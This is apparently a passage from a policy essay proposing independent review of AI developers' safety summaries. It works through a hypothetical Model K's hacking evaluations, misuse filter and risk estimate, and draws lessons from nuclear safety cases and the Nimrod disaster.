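| Claim | Type of claim | Level of review | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| K completed 8 of 50 hacking tasks, and the limit is 10. | Recomputable | Reasonable assurance | Scores all 50 attempts again |
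| K had no hacking tools. | Checkable against internal records | Reasonable assurance | Reads the test settings and the record of each attempt |
| K would probably complete more tasks with tools. | Judgment | Reviewer's opinion | Runs the tasks again with tools |
| The filter stopped 188 of 200 requests in English. | Recomputable | Reasonable assurance | Reads the requests and runs them through the filter again |
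| The filter checks the public's conversations, but not those with staff and contractors. | Checkable against internal records | Reasonable assurance | Compares filter records with conversation records, first in a trial and again after a month of public use |
| An outside company, which the developer paid, tested an earlier version for five days. | Checkable against internal records | Limited assurance | Reads the contract and asks the company |
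| The chance of a catastrophe is below 1% if nobody steals K. | Judgment | Reviewer's opinion | Examines the argument and looks for evidence against it |

Reasonable assurance costs more, but the summary contains only a few claims and a mistake could be very serious. Limited assurance is enough for the claim about outside testing, because an error there would be less dangerous and the other company can confirm the facts. The rule should not use the word "assurance" for judgments, because readers might think the reviewer had verified the 1% figure.

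When the reviewer runs the hacking tasks with the usual tools, K completes 30. The summary's statement that K "would probably complete more" was true, but it is now far too vague. The reviewer asks for a correction, and the developer replaces the sentence with "An outside reviewer gave it those tools, and it completed 30." Readers of the summary can now see that staying within the limit is not very reassuring.

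### Criteria that do not yet exist

There is no accepted standard for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough. This is a serious objection to giving assurance on the 1% estimate, but a much less serious one for the five claims that are not judgments, because those need only ordinary definitions, such as what counts as completing a task or stopping a request. The rule should require developers to record these definitions before testing, so that they can't choose them to suit the results.

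A regulator could borrow some of ONR's criteria for the document as a whole. ONR expects a safety case to be accurate, usable by its readers, supported by verifiable evidence, and balanced, which means recognising weaknesses and uncertainty as well as strengths. The developer's first draft would fail the balance criterion because it describes the filter's "high efficacy" but not its gaps. ONR also warns against relying on expert judgment without enough challenge, so a reviewer could ask who made the 1% estimate and whether anyone argued against it.

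The criteria do not have to be perfect at the start, since even a long-established regulator is still simplifying its own. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator has replaced two of its guides with one so that inspectors can concentrate on what matters.

Borrowing them does not guarantee safety, however. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases actually achieve.

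### Choosing and paying the reviewer

The developer could choose and pay the reviewer, as Illinois will allow. This is simple but gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient. Government staff could do the reviews instead, but the government may lack people with the right skills and struggle to recruit them.

The best compromise is probably for the developer to pay the regulator a fee, and for the regulator to assign an accredited reviewer and replace the reviewer every few years. Studies of sustainability reports found little sign that companies dismiss practitioners who find errors, so the case for this arrangement is not conclusive. But it would remove an obvious conflict of interest at little extra cost.

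Few people can review AI safety documents well. METR, one of the most experienced organisations in the field, took about two months to review one section of a risk report and publish the result. A regulator could start with the most capable models from the largest developers and divide the work among specialists. For example, a statistician can rescore the hacking tests without knowing any biology.

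Strict independence rules could make the shortage worse, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* argues that inspectors who have never worked in an industry are poorly placed to make proportionate decisions about it. The rule could allow former employees of AI developers to be reviewers, but bar them from reviewing any company they own shares in or have worked for in the past two years, say.

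If there are still too few good reviewers, it would be better to review fewer documents than to accept poor reviews, which could give the public false confidence.

### What the public can see

The developer should publish the summary and the full report, with any redactions. The reviewer should publish its own conclusion, what it did to check each claim, and which corrections the developer made. METR's lists of withdrawn objections show that this is possible.

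Developers who worry about helping criminals can usually still write clearly about dangerous subjects, because the danger is in the details and the public needs only the result. For example, a developer can report that its filter missed 12 requests without printing the requests.

It is harder when the limitation itself is dangerous to publish. Suppose all 12 requests used the same trick. The developer could write, "The 12 requests had something in common. We have not published it because it would help people get past the filter." The public would then know that the filter has a specific weakness, and the reviewer could examine it. The rule could state:

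> The developer may withhold the details of a limitation for security reasons, but must disclose that the limitation exists.

The regulator would need the power to grant an exception in the rare case where even this would be dangerous.

For Model K, the reviewer's conclusion might read:

> We checked the safety summary for Model K, version 3.1. In our opinion, the statements about the hacking tests and the filter are accurate and leave out nothing important. We scored every hacking test again, repeated the filter test, and compared the filter's records with every conversation in a trial. We will compare them again after a month of public use and publish the result. We did less work on the statement about outside testing. We read the contract and asked the company that did the tests, and found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong. We do not think the evidence shows that the chance of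 a catastrophe is below 1%. The developer made this estimate when it knew only that Model K had completed 8 hacking tasks. The model completed 30 with hackers' tools, and the developer has not explained why its estimate is unchanged. We did not check how easily someone could steal Model K. The developer added the result of 30 tasks at our request. It removed two passages from the full report for security reasons, and we read both and agree with their removal. These conclusions do not apply to later versions of Model K.

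The reviewer describes the work done instead of relying on the terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance", because many people misjudge the difference between them. The reviewer also makes clear in the conclusion that an accurate summary does not mean the model is safe. The reviewer accepts all the factual claims but not the developer's main judgment.

### When a developer fails

The consequences should depend on what went wrong.

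| Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Readers misunderstand the summary. | The developer rewrites the unclear passages and tests them on new people. |
| A claim is false. | The developer corrects it. The regulator can fine a developer that refuses or that knew the claim was false. |
| The developer withholds evidence. | The reviewer gives no conclusion on the claim and explains why. The regulator can order access or impose a fine. |
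| The reviewer disagrees with a judgment. | The developer publishes a reply. There is no fine. |

Fining developers for disputed judgments would discourage them from giving estimates such as "below 1%", and they would go back to writing "very low".

The AI regulator could bar a developer from releasing a model until the summary has passed its comprehension test and the reviewer has published a first conclusion, just as the SEC could delay a sale of securities. This would delay some useful products, so the regulator should set a deadline for the reviewer and exempt urgent security fixes. METR once sent a developer a draft review two weeks after starting, which suggests the delay need not be long.

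This would not stop the developer from releasing Model K despite the reviewer's doubts. A legislator who wanted to prevent that would need a separate law on which models are too dangerous to release.

Developers might also respond to the rule with boilerplate, as companies did after the SEC criticised the MD&A in 2003. AI tools may make this easier. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US companies' risk factors. AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Risk factors written with more help from AI were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised and less specific to the company. Investors also traded less after these filings, which may mean they learned less from them. The tools are not necessarily the cause, because companies with little new to report may use AI more.

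Requiring specific facts, such as the number of requests the filter missed, leaves less room for boilerplate. The regulator could compare each summary with the developer's last one and ask about sentences that stayed the same although the model had changed. ONR expects companies to disclose how they have used AI in a safety case, and AI developers could disclose how they have used it in their own safety documents. The decline in plain writing after 2000 suggests that none of this will work for long if the regulator loses interest.

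### Testing the draft on the Nimrod disaster

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had reached a very hot air pipe, probably after overflowing during in-flight refuelling.

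The aircraft had a safety case, which was meant to find such dangers. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concludes in the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that a competent safety case would have prevented the disaster.

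*MASSC Issue 3* describes false statements in the Nimrod safety case. BAE said that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, but that would not excuse the false statements. The table shows whether the draft rule would have exposed them and the other main failures.

| What went wrong | Would the draft rule have exposed it? |
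|---|---|
| BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave the impression that it had finished. | Yes. BAE would have had to disclose the gaps in its summary, and a reviewer could have counted them. |
| QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. | Probably. QinetiQ would have had to publish what it did to check each claim. |
| The safety case described a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started. There was no such system. | Only if the reviewer looked at an aircraft as well as the documents. |
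| It stated that the hot pipe was in use only when the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight. | Only if the reviewer asked the people who flew the aircraft. |
| It did not mention that fuel from a valve could run back into the aircraft near the pipe, although this kind of leak had happened before. | No. The reviewer starts with the claims in the summary, and there was no claim to check. |

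The last three failures suggest two additions to the draft. First, the reviewer should inspect safeguards in operation and speak privately to the people who run them. For Model K, this means watching the filter work and interviewing its engineers as well as their managers. Second, the reviewer should read the developer's records of past incidents to look for risks missing from the summary.

Another cause of the disaster was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. No rule can fully prevent this mistake, and reviewers of AI models may make a similar one if they rely too much on a model's months of public use without a disaster. That record is real evidence, but it is weak evidence about rare events.

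*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) criticises safety cases for being too long and obscure and for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. It also criticises auditors for tending to check the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and having people who know the equipment write them, instead of outside consultants. The draft rule follows this advice by having the developer write the summary and the outsider only check it. According to Haddon-Cave's public statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

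### Where the comparison with companies fails

The older rules for corporate reports are an imperfect guide, partly because market prices are a poor measure of the value of a clear AI safety document. Researchers could estimate the value of clearer prospectuses from share prices and bond yields, but an AI developer's share price, if it has one, mostly reflects its expected profits and not the harm its models might do to other people. A developer may therefore lose nothing by publishing a vague summary. The regulator would have to produce its own evidence that the rule works, for example by publishing the results of comprehension tests and the number of corrections every year.

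The people at risk also have fewer choices than investors do. Shareholders who dislike a company's risks can sell their shares, but someone whose hospital is attacked by a hacker using Model K may never have heard of the model. Assurance practitioners treat a misstatement as material if it could change a reader's decision, but many people who read an AI safety summary have no decision to make. The rule should instead define a misstatement as material if it could change a reasonable person's view of how likely or how serious the harm is.

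Compensation is also less useful, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth and money can't make up for deaths. This is another reason to check the most important claims before release and to pay for a more thorough outside review than most companies buy for their sustainability reports.

Finally, an annual report describes a completed year, but a developer can change a model several times in a few months. Hazards Forum points out that even a continuously updated system must have a fixed version for inspectors to assess. The reviewer's conclusion should therefore apply only to a named version of the model and its safeguards. If the developer gave Model K new tools or turned off the filter for some customers, it would have to update the summary and ask the reviewer to check the affected claims. Minor changes would not need a new review, but the rule should define "minor"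 in advance, because a developer in a hurry will be tempted to define it too broadly.
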